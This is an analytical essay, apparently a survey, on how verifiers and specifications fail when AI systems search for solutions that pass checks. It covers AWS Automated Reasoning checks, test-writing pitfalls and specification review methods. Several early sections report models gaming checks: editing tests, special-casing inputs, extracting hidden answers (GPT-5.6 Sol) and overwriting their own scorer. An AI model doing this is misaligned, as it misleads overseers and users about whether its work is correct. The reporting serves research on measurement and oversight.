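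The survey describes a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a verifier for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain trigger word. Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier didn't have this flaw. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought. A low average error rate therefore doesn't make a verifier safe to train against if its errors are easy to learn. In another study in the survey, a model trained against an LLM judge came to use the same empty phrase in 94% of its outputs.

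In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this also happens with the ordinary gaps in a widely used test suite. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 MBPP exercises. One copy earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105. Zhang repeated this five times, for 400 training steps each, and had registered the main analyses in advance.

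The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.37 percentage points. But on new exercises, the copy trained on the weak tests was only 0.20 points behind, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. About 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because the stronger tests were faulty or the exercise was unclear.

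The tests accepted wrong programs about as often at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. So the model was rewarded for mistakes it would have made anyway, rather than learning to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

This is good evidence that weak tests don't always spoil training, but it comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which may not be able to find much to exploit in 400 steps. A more capable searcher found more in an audit by Rajan, where a program looked for patches that were known to be wrong but would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could learn from its failures. The tests were the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the search.

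### Tests that contradict the instructions

It is often hard to tell whether a model exploited a test or made an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this doubt by making honest success impossible. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and alters the tests to contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong output. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different outputs for the same input. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and report any contradiction. No useful candidate can pass, so p = 0 and every accepted solution is a false acceptance.

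GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. Models changed the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or interfered with the way the program compared results. The models are now a year old and the tasks are artificial, so these rates say little about how often current models do this in ordinary work. But the way the rates responded to changes in the set-up should still interest anyone who runs a coding agent:

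| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop at a flawed test, instead of looser ones | GPT-5's rate on conflicting puzzles fell from 92% to 1% |
| A way to hand the task back to a person | GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% |
| Hiding the tests | Rates fell almost to zero, but models also solved fewer normal tasks |
| Several submissions with feedback, instead of one | The average rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38% |

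The effects varied between models. The option to hand back the task made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1 than to GPT-5. The result in the last row is a problem for the LLM-Modulo loop, which relies on feedback after each rejection. Feedback also raised the average score on normal SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, so it made both legitimate solutions and exploits more common.

In June 2026, cheating made the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol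 extracted information about hidden tests or answers.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Its usual method counts every attempt that involves cheating as a failure and gives 11.3 hours. This may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting those attempts as successes measures the ability to get past the verifier, and gives an estimate more than 20 times as long, far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. The estimates also depend on METR having noticed the cheating. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model's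 abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Leaving nothing to exploit

Advocates of formal methods reply that if the verifier is sound and the specification is strong enough, a system will find only good solutions however hard it searches. In the formula, a = 0 makes the useful share 100% for any p above zero, so even a terrible generator is safe to use. Stroebl and colleagues partly agree, since they class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers to which their limits don't apply. According to Gupta and Joshi, an earlier review by Srivastava and Aggarwal argued that verifiable rewards almost eliminate this kind of exploitation, because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

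For some tasks the reply is correct. Nobody can exploit a verifier for the 24 puzzle that checks the numbers and the arithmetic.

A sound verifier isn't enough to make a exactly zero, however. First, the user must want every solution that meets S (A ⊆ U), and a proof checker doesn't ensure this. Most of Aletheia's correct solutions to Erdős problems answered questions that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, because those solutions were easy to find. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, 398 of them confirmed mechanically, though the count isn't an error rate. Some statements were unintentionally trivial, and others were impossible to prove. A system rewarded for proofs would find the trivial statements first.

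The world assumptions K must also hold for the plans that a search selects. Suppose one air fare in a thousand is misprinted at a tenth of the real price. A traveller who picks a flight at random will probably never encounter a misprint. A program that looks for the cheapest trip will choose the misprinted fare whenever it suits the dates, and a sound verifier will confirm that the plan is within budget. So an assumption that is true for 99.9% of the data can be false for most of the plans an optimiser returns. Estimates of P(W) from ordinary use can therefore be much too low for a system that searches.

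If a system searches for whatever the verifier accepts, the verifier has to be sound in practice, even against candidates that nobody would write by accident. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past Lean's kernel by using a definition that no mathematician would have had a reason to try.

Finally, the system must not be able to alter the verifier, the specification or the record of the result. In one training experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a small model could overwrite the program that scored it. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks. Running the verifier on a computer the model can't reach would prevent this.

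A specification that falls short of these requirements can still be worth improving. With p = 0.01, reducing a from 5% to 0.5% raises the useful share from 17% to 67%. This assumes the candidates stay the same. If the system can learn from its rejections, closing nine of ten gaps may achieve much less, because the system can learn to exploit the tenth.

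## Who writes the specification

Kambhampati and colleagues divide the work of specification in the LLM-Modulo framework between domain experts and end users. The experts settle the domain model "once per domain", including which actions exist, what each one requires and what it changes. End users complete their own request "once per problem". An LLM makes suggestions to both groups, and the experts correct or approve the domain model before a verifier such as VAL uses it. People don't have to prompt the LLM between rounds, partly because that would take too much of their time.

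This division gives each decision to someone who is likely to know the answer. The expert knows how long it takes to change planes, and the traveller knows that she wants a rest. But the traveller to Myrtle Beach who can't climb stairs may still be given a room on the third floor. The expert doesn't know about her, and she may not mention stairs because she expects every hotel to have a lift. Even if she thinks of it, she can't state her condition in a PDDL goal unless the expert has defined a relation between rooms and lifts, because a goal can use only the types and relations in the domain file.

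Approving a model "once per domain" also relies on the domain staying the same. If an airline changes its baggage rules in May, the expert who approved the model in April is no longer checking it, and a traveller who books in June will assume it is still right. Someone therefore has to be responsible for noticing such changes.

Experts and users are not the only possible authors:

| Author | Usually knows | Usually lacks |
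|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | How things work and what often goes wrong | The circumstances of a particular user |
| End user | What the result is for | The formal language, and risks they have never met |
| Benchmark author | What a program can score consistently | A real person who has to live with the result |
| Vendor | What its tool can express and check | The customer's business and its exceptions |
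| Regulator | Harm to many users, and to people who aren't users | The details of a product or case |
| Language model | Common conventions and many formal languages | Facts about this user that nobody has told it |

People often reuse a specification for purposes its author didn't have in mind. TravelPlanner needed code that could score many itineraries automatically, which was a reason to leave out conditions that call for judgement. When Gundawar and colleagues turned that code into critics for the LLM-Modulo loop, a plan could count as correct without meeting those conditions.

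### Critics written by language models

An LLM can also write the critics. In 2024, Gundawar and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-Turbo, giving it each critic's objective, the plan format, and the data and functions it could use. They list eight critics that it wrote, which check things like budget, room type and restaurant variety. When they compared the model's code with the benchmark's existing code, they found that the model's code typically needed only small changes, such as corrections to syntax or function calls.

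The researchers didn't report an error rate, and their comparison tests only part of the job of writing a specification. They had already decided what each critic should check, so GPT-4-Turbo only had to turn their decisions into code. They also compared its code with the existing code, so a perfect score would have meant reproducing the existing code's gaps. For example, the benchmark's critics didn't flag the location of the room in Brooklyn, and a critic that matched them wouldn't either.

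It is harder to evaluate how well an LLM decides what to check. Kambhampati and colleagues report that an LLM could list the types of critic needed for travel planning, with light human supervision. Such a list may well include conditions that a hurried expert would forget. But the researchers don't report how many important conditions the LLM missed, and counting those would require a complete list from another source.

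More recent models write better formal rules. According to *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), the best LLMs now write logical constraints that work about as well as handmade ones in systems that combine neural networks with logic. Smaller models can still struggle, and the results depend on how well somebody first describes the constraint. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), which used small programming tasks, likewise concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

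*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that the guarantee still holds when an LLM translates a problem into Lean and Lean checks the result, because the translator is part of the system that proposes solutions and the sound verifier still decides what gets through. This is true of the formal statement, but as with the PDDL translations, that statement may not be what the user asked for.

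Checking the translation is difficult too. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes feedback from logical solvers as rigorous but partial. An LLM can evaluate the whole meaning of a sentence, but its evaluation isn't guaranteed to be correct.

### When one model writes both the solution and the check

A check is most useful when whoever writes it makes different mistakes from whoever writes the solution. If one model writes both, it may misread the request in the same way each time.

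*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) describes a request to "check if two words have the same characters". The LLM wrote a program that counted how often each character appeared, so it tested whether the words were anagrams. The intended test was only whether the same characters appeared in both words, however often each one occurred. When the researchers changed the wording to "same set of unique characters", the new program passed all the tests.

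Those tests came from someone else. Suppose the LLM had written its own, using the same reading:

| Words | Intended answer | Program's answer | Answer the LLM's test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| listen, silent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| cat, dog | No | No | No |
| aab, ab | Yes | No | No |

The program passes all three tests. The third test uses the right pair of words, but its expected answer is wrong.

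Suppose a request is easy to misread in one particular way, and a model makes that mistake 10% of the time when writing the program and 10% when writing the tests. Assume also that the tests reject the program whenever the two are based on different readings.

| | Independent misreadings | Tests repeat 80% of the program's misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 88% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 8% |
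| Readings differ, so the program fails | 18% | 4% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

In the second column, 96% of programs pass instead of 82%, but a passing program is almost seven times as likely to be wrong. Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would choose the worse arrangement.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured part of this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write programs for three collections of Python tasks, and kept the programs that ran but gave some wrong outputs. The same model then wrote tests, either in the conversation that already contained the faulty program or in a new one with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written with the faulty program in the conversation detected about 14% of the faults,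 compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone.

The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. In related experiments, asking a model that had seen the program to reason step by step, or to question its own tests, didn't close the gap. The number of tests and the amount of code they ran couldn't explain it either. In many cases, the tests written from the description triggered the faults less frequently than the others, yet they detected more. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in the expected answers, as with "aab" and "ab".

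Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. They discarded any program that failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the hardest one for each task. The experiment also changed only what the model could see. A new conversation hides the faulty program but uses the same model, with the same tendencies, so we can't tell how many of the remaining 75% of faults went undetected because of a shared misreading.

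*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that tests were more likely to pass incorrect code if they were written with that code in view. Its results also suggest that models were misled less by their own code than by code from elsewhere. Hiding the program from whoever writes the tests is therefore sensible even when the program and tests come from different models.

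Having a second model write the tests should help when the two models misread different requests, but sometimes they misread the same one. Every model in *Tests as Prompt* (2025) made all seven types of coding error that the researchers identified, although models can make the same type of error without misreading a request in the same way. More worryingly, all six LLMs that Councilman and colleagues tried chose the same wrong reading of a request to copy a file from one path to another, so tests from any of them would probably have accepted a program from any other.

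Translating a rule back into English also catches only some errors. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had LLMs translate Texas statutes into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then compared the two logical versions. Rules that failed this comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed, so a failure is a useful warning. But if the first translation is wrong and the other two are accurate, the logical versions will agree and both will be wrong.

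### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a verifier that checks chatbot answers against a company's own rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* suggests using it for such things as mortgage approvals, insurance and employee benefits. The process has five steps:

1. The company uploads a document that contains its rules, such as a staff handbook.
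2. LLMs turn the document into formal rules and a list of variables, each with a description in plain English.
3. The company reviews the result and tests it on example questions, deciding for itself what the right verdict on each should be.
4. When the chatbot answers a question, several LLMs separately translate the question and answer into those variables.
5. A solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

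The people who wrote the handbook supply the rules for the specification, an LLM drafts the formal version, and the company approves it. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends showing the handbook's writers a report that links each formal rule to the sentences it came from, so that they can check the rules without reading logic.

One of AWS's examples is a rule that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave. If someone says they are full-time and have been there for 18 months, the answer "Yes, you are eligible" is valid. Elsewhere in the documentation, a similar rule says "at least 12 months". These are separate examples, but if an LLM translated a handbook's "at least 12 months" into a formal rule as "more than 12 months", the rule would not prove that someone who had worked there for exactly 12 months was eligible, although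 the handbook says they are.

The main findings are:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The answer follows from the rules and the facts given |
| Invalid | The answer contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true or false, depending on facts not given |
| Impossible | The facts given contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other |
| Translation ambiguous | The LLMs didn't agree closely enough on a translation |

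The solver can be very good at finding cases that people and LLMs overlook. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives an example in which a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot says no, and two Claude models wrongly judged that answer valid. The normal price is $35.75, but the solver found that a visitor who buys 15 credits for $9 pays about $35.34, even though using credits reduces the senior discount.

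*Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a page in the AWS user guide, explains that the solver's step is mathematically sound but the translation may contain errors. The confidence score measures how many of the LLMs agree on the translation, so it can be perfect even if they all make the same mistake. A "valid" finding also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service might find this valid. It would probably list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, which AWS advises customers to treat as a warning.

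AWS's technical reference is worded much less carefully. *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding* describes valid claims as "definitively true", with "no possible alternative interpretations". A developer who reads only that page could easily trust the finding too much. The service doesn't block anything by itself, so the developer has to decide what the chatbot does with each finding.

An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals (10 of 1,689 were). Logicians use the word differently. Rejecting everything would give a perfect score, so the researchers also report that the service approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. These figures are for policies that no human had reviewed.

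In a small case study based on Ryanair's refund policy, human review raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none out of 18. However, zero out of 18 is compatible with a true wrong-approval rate of about 15%, and the reviewers had used some of the tests while revising the policy. The revision took several hours and included reconciling a general rule, that passengers who don't take an operating flight get no refund, with exceptions elsewhere in the document, such as for passengers denied boarding.

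Other problems needed a decision about what the policy should mean, which logic alone could not settle. For example, under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes people who took the delayed flight anyway.

In June 2026 AWS added a feature that automatically changes the policy until it passes the customer's tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) also describes a second feature, which rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations less frequent. Both could save a lot of work. But whoever writes the tests now also writes part of the policy, and a mistaken expected answer can become a rule. If the LLMs disagree because the original sentence is unclear, as with the five-hour delay, a better description makes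 them agree on a reading that may not be the one the company wanted.

### Contracts and the gaps that courts fill

AWS lists "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of a rule that is too vague to extract well. A company may have chosen those words deliberately, because it can't predict every reason for a refund and trusts its staff to judge.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare giving an AI system an objective to writing a contract. Economists have long known that contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything that might happen, agreeing on what to do in every case would cost too much, and courts can't check some conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers of AI systems, however careful, should expect the objectives they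 write to be incomplete for similar reasons.

They discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its way, the reward gives it no reason to avoid the vase. A human worker's contract might not mention vases either, but the worker would walk around the vase. People know what others expect of them, and a court can read terms into a contract that the parties never wrote down. Human contracts work as well as they do because shared expectations and courts fill many of the gaps.

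A verifier checks only the conditions written in the specification, S. If S requires only that the boxes reach the other side, a plan that breaks the vase passes, even if people wanted the vase intact. A court might ask what the parties would have agreed if they had thought of the vase, but a verifier does not fill such gaps.

The comparison has limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly discuss AI systems that pursue an objective, whereas a verifier can set a pass mark, which can limit the damage. Courts are slow and expensive, they usually step in after the harm, and their rulings can surprise both sides. Someone applying for a loan may prefer a fixed rule that treats every applicant alike to an official's judgement. A verifier suits such a rule if there is some way to appeal.

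Designers could add another critic to the loop, an LLM that predicts what a reasonable person would object to. It might well save the vase, but its judgement wouldn't be guaranteed. Amazon's "satisfiable" finding is a more modest approach. It means that the rules don't settle the answer, so the company can pass the question to a person. This works only for gaps that the policy's variables can express. To catch the fake doctor's note, somebody has to read the list of untranslated parts.

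### Whose intent, and who pays for mistakes

So far U has been the set of solutions that one user would accept. A refund chatbot also has an operator, the airline, and its answers can affect other people. If U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the solutions that the user, the operator and third parties would accept, a specification that satisfies everybody needs:

*A ⊆ U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ U₃*

When a passenger wants a refund and the airline doesn't want to pay, there may be no answer that both would accept. A verifier can only apply the choice made by whoever wrote the specification. With Automated Reasoning checks, the operator writes it, which here is the airline, so "valid" means that an answer agrees with the airline's policy. If the policy denies a refund that the law requires, the chatbot can deny it too and still receive a finding of "valid".

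Third parties often have no say in the specification. A traveller and a rental company may both be happy with a flat for a late party, but the neighbours would not be. A regulator can represent such people by adding a condition that neither the traveller nor the company can remove. The regulator can't know every building, so the condition will probably be too strict for some flats and too lenient for others.

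How people measure a verifier also depends on whose interests they have in mind. An and colleagues chose their definition of soundness after talking to customers, who are companies that run chatbots and want to know how often any request leads to a wrong approval. That rate is 0.6%. A passenger who has just received an approved answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. In the main experiment, the service approved 179 answers, and 10 of them (5.6%) were wrong.

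The harm also falls on different people. If the chatbot wrongly promises a refund, either the airline pays it or the passenger makes plans with money that never comes. If the service fails to approve a correct answer, the airline may have to pay an employee to handle the question while the passenger waits. An and colleagues consider low approval an acceptable trade-off in regulated industries, where a wrong approval can do serious harm. That is reasonable if staff answer quickly, but if they take three weeks, the airline is avoiding mistakes by making the passenger wait.

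### Experts or users

The case for leaving the specification to experts is that they know things users have no reason to know, such as which drugs are dangerous together or how long a connection takes. They can also be more thorough, because several hours of work on a refund policy make sense if thousands of passengers will use it, but no passenger would spend that long on one refund. Other experts can review a shared specification, as mathematicians do with formal versions of Erdős's problems, and complaints from early users can lead to corrections that help later ones. Users can also be wrong about what they want. A traveller who insists on the cheapest flight may not realise that it lands after the last train, and an expert can add a condition on arrival time that she will be glad of.

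The case for letting users write the specification is that they know what the result is for and have to live with it. An expert could study hotels for years without learning that a particular traveller can't climb stairs, but she could say so in one sentence. Travellers' tastes also differ, and a mistake in a shared specification affects everybody who relies on it. Users can revise their own specifications when their circumstances change, without waiting for an expert to do it. They also have no employer whose costs they need to keep down. An airline's expert may honestly believe that a strict refund policy is right, but passengers have good reason to want a second opinion.

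These arguments are mostly about different parts of the specification. Experts have the better claim to write the world assumptions K, because a traveller's wishes don't change how long it takes to cross an airport. The requirement R is better left to users, as long as they can add conditions that the expert didn't think of. Neither should be able to remove the conditions that protect other people. The traveller's need to avoid stairs belongs in R, but she depends on the expert to include lifts in the domain file and on somebody to ask whether she needs one.

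## Checking a specification against what the user meant

Only the traveller can say whether a specification for her trip describes what she wants. Lahiri calls checking this match one of the most important open problems in the field, because programmers can test a program against its specification but have no independent standard for the specification itself. Tools can make the traveller's check easier by changing what she has to look at, since some questions are much easier to answer than others.

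### The case for short specifications

The main argument for relying on verification anyway is that a specification can be much shorter than the program it describes. "Return the items received, in ascending order" is nearly a complete specification for a sorting program. A fast sorting program may take hundreds of lines, and a reader would have to follow all of them to rule out a bug.

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification common by writing the proofs. By 2009, verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 microkernel had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Kleppmann argues that if AI writes the proofs, people could ignore AI-written code as they already ignore the machine code a compiler produces. They would still have to check that the proved properties are the ones they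 care about. He concedes that this takes expertise and that subtleties can get lost in translation between ordinary and formal language, but he considers the risk manageable.

In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes how Anthropic used AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. He says that nobody is formally verifying the result. Few people would want to read that much code, but the property that CompCert's developers proved, that a compiled program behaves like the original, fits in one sentence.

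But that sentence relies on formal definitions of the C language and the processor, which are long, and one of CompCert's bugs arose because the processor's definition omitted a limit. Many people can share the work of reviewing these definitions, because they apply to every program. Much everyday software has no short description. A payroll program has to follow every rule about overtime, tax and sick leave, so its specification may be almost as long as the code.

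Writing a specification is surely much quicker than writing a proof by hand, as Kleppmann says, but writing the right one can still be hard. Bertrand Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, describes prompting an AI as a form of requirements engineering, which he ranks among the hardest disciplines in the field.

### How well people judge short specifications

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that claimed people could easily interpret formal specifications. None of the papers had tested this on anyone other than its authors, so the three researchers ran their own test with 62 people.

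The participants looked at rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which can state, for example, that a robot must reach the flag within a certain time and always keep away from its opponents. For each set of rules, participants had to choose one of three answers:

- every plan that follows the rules wins the game
- some plans that follow the rules lose
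- no plan can follow the rules.

On average they answered 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45%. Random guessing among three answers would give about 33%. But half of the rule sets in the pool were valid, meaning every permitted plan won, so always choosing the first answer would have given about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid rules correctly and misjudged rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In the terms used earlier, finding one would show that the user wants some accepted plan, but the question was whether the user wants every accepted plan (A ⊆ U).

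Neither translating the formulas into English nor presenting the rules as a decision tree made a significant difference, although participants preferred the English version. The 13 people who knew formal methods well tended to score somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu told Foy (2023), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, that each set of rules was equivalent to no more than a paragraph of text.

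Siu and colleagues don't claim that professionals reviewing real robots would do this badly. The game was new to the participants, and a wrong answer cost them only 67 cents. Training may not be enough to solve the problem, though. In the follow-up *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tried to improve people's checking with active learning, a standard teaching method, but overall accuracy was still not high.

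The study weakens the assumption that a specification is easy to check because it is short. The participants had little to read, but they had to think about every plan the rules allowed. The study doesn't show that people should read the code instead, because none of the participants reviewed a program, and they might well have been unable to check 100,000 lines of code at all.

People seem to do better with single cases. In *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023), students and researchers judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula in a related logic. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found a higher success rate than in their own experiment. The comparison is rough, because the students and researchers had studied the logic and had only two answers to choose from, but it suggests that asking users about examples may help.

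### Mutation: changing correct outputs

In mutation testing of a specification, the examples are inputs with their correct outputs. The method that Lahiri describes has four steps:

1. Collect some inputs and the correct output for each.
2. Check that the specification accepts every correct output. If it rejects one, it is too strong.
3. Change each output so that it becomes wrong, for instance by dropping an element.
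4. Count how many of the changed outputs the specification rejects. If it accepts a wrong one, it is too weak.

None of this requires a program, so people can check the specification before anyone writes the code.

Lahiri applies it to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. The specification had two conditions:

- *if x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b*
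- *no element appears twice in the result*.

Suppose *a* is [1,2,3] and *b* is [2,3,4], so the correct result is [2,3]. The last column of the table shows what happens when "if" in the first condition becomes "if and only if", with *x is in a and x is in b* as the test for being in the result:

| Output | With "if … then" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3] | Accepted | Accepted |
| [2,3,4] | Rejected | Rejected |
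| [2,2,3] | Rejected | Rejected |
| [2] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [ ] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [3,2] | Accepted | Accepted |

The original specification accepts an empty list because the list has no elements that could break either condition. A program that returns an empty list for every input would meet the specification, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Across the whole collection, the automated check found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

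Someone still has to interpret the results. In the last row, whether [3,2] is wrong depends on whether the user cares about order. For tasks with several correct outputs, the method therefore reports the share of changes that the specification rejects instead of a pass or fail.

The method can find only errors that the chosen inputs and changes reveal. If the user wants to keep duplicates that appear in both lists, then [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2], which the corrected specification forbids. Only an example with repeated elements would reveal this error. Lahiri points out that the changes should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Someone who knows the intent also has to supply the correct outputs, because an LLM that writes both the outputs and the specification may misread the request the same way in each.

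### Asking where candidate programs disagree

TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, looks for the examples most worth asking about. It works as follows:

1. The user describes the program in ordinary language.
2. An LLM writes several candidate programs and some tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed output.
3. TiCoder gives priority to tests on which the candidates disagree.
4. The user answers "Yes", "No" or "Undef" (undefined) to each test.
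5. TiCoder runs the candidates and uses the answers to discard or rank them. It keeps the approved tests for checking later versions.

Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The user first confirms that [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3]. TiCoder then shows the user [2,2] as a possible output for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. The user rejects it, so TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeated elements. The user didn't have to read any code or notice beforehand that the request was unclear.

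A yes-or-no answer is most useful when it splits the candidate programs evenly. If eight programs each behave differently, three well-chosen questions can be enough to find the right one. But a question about an input on which seven of the eight agree may rule out only one program.

In a small study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. Their mental workload also fell, and most preferred using it. However, the study used benchmark exercises, and the developers still misjudged about one program in six with TiCoder. People who don't program may find it harder to predict the right output, especially when it is more complicated than a short list.

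TiCoder can't ask the user about a misreading that all the candidates share, such as the one six LLMs shared of the ambiguous request to copy a file. According to Lahiri, generating enough different candidates also takes a lot of resources for large programs.

### Translating the specification back

Back-translation starts from the formal statement and translates it into English. *New open tool* announces claimcheck, an open tool that does this using LLMs with no access to the original requirement. The tool then compares the English with the requirement and flags any disagreement.

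Hiding the requirement matters because an LLM that has just read "return the elements the two lists share" may describe the formula in the same words, even if they don't match its meaning. An LLM that sees only GPT-4's specification might write: "Everything in the result is in both lists, and nothing appears twice." A careful reader can then notice that the result isn't required to contain *all* the shared elements, though this omission is easy to miss.

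Claimcheck compares the English with the original requirement, so unlike the solver-based check on the Texas statutes, it can catch an error in the first translation even if the later steps are accurate. But no solver can check whether two English sentences mean the same thing, so this final comparison is less reliable.

Back-translation can also hide an ambiguity. Suppose a user asks for duplicates to be removed, meaning that every repeated number should go, but the formula keeps one copy of each. If the LLM describes the formula as "removes duplicates", the description still matches the request. Adding a worked example to each description would help. The English versions in the capture-the-flag study followed the formulas closely, and people found them no easier to judge. A looser paraphrase might be easier to read, but it is also more likely to drop a condition.

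Mirchev, Costea and Singh (2024) use a method that first repairs a program, its specification and a test until all three are consistent, then translates the result into ordinary language for the developer to inspect. The method increased the share of generated programs that could be verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The developer's inspection is still necessary because all three may be consistent but rest on the same misreading of what the developer meant.

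### A formal language that users can read

Another option is to write the specification in a language that needs no translation. Councilman and colleagues built a system called Astrogator for Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. Its formal queries read almost like English. One example is:

*move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"*

The word "remote" appears twice in the query because the request to copy a file didn't specify which computer each path refers to. The user confirms the query, an LLM writes a program, and Astrogator checks the program against the query.

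This way, the user doesn't have to notice errors that only a specialist would recognise. For example, to set an environment variable called `key`, some LLM-written programs replaced any line that began with those three letters, so they could also overwrite a variable called `keys`. The user only has to confirm which variable should change. Likewise, the query can say "numpy" even though the package for that Python library is called `python3-numpy` on Debian. Astrogator looks up the package name in a knowledge base, which must also be correct.

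A query can still leave things out. If the user asks to download a project with the tool git, one program may work only if git is already installed, while another installs it first. Either could be wrong for a particular user, who may not have git or may not want anything installed. Councilman and colleagues designed the system to list each program's additional actions and assumptions and ask the user about them, so that users don't have to foresee such details.

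On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. In these tests it accepted any program that matched the query, without asking about extra assumptions. The figures therefore describe the verifier and don't measure how often users would approve a wrong query. The capture-the-flag study is a good reason to test that separately. The approach also depends on a narrow field with familiar concepts, such as files, users and packages. A readable query language for software in general would be much harder to design.

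### How well AI systems write specifications

Two benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, test whether an AI system can turn a description of a programming task into a formal specification in Lean. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, report the best results on VERINA in their comparison, with a method called VeriSpecGen that combines several of the ideas above:

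1. An LLM breaks the description into separate requirements.
2. For each requirement, it writes correct examples, wrong outputs and invalid inputs.
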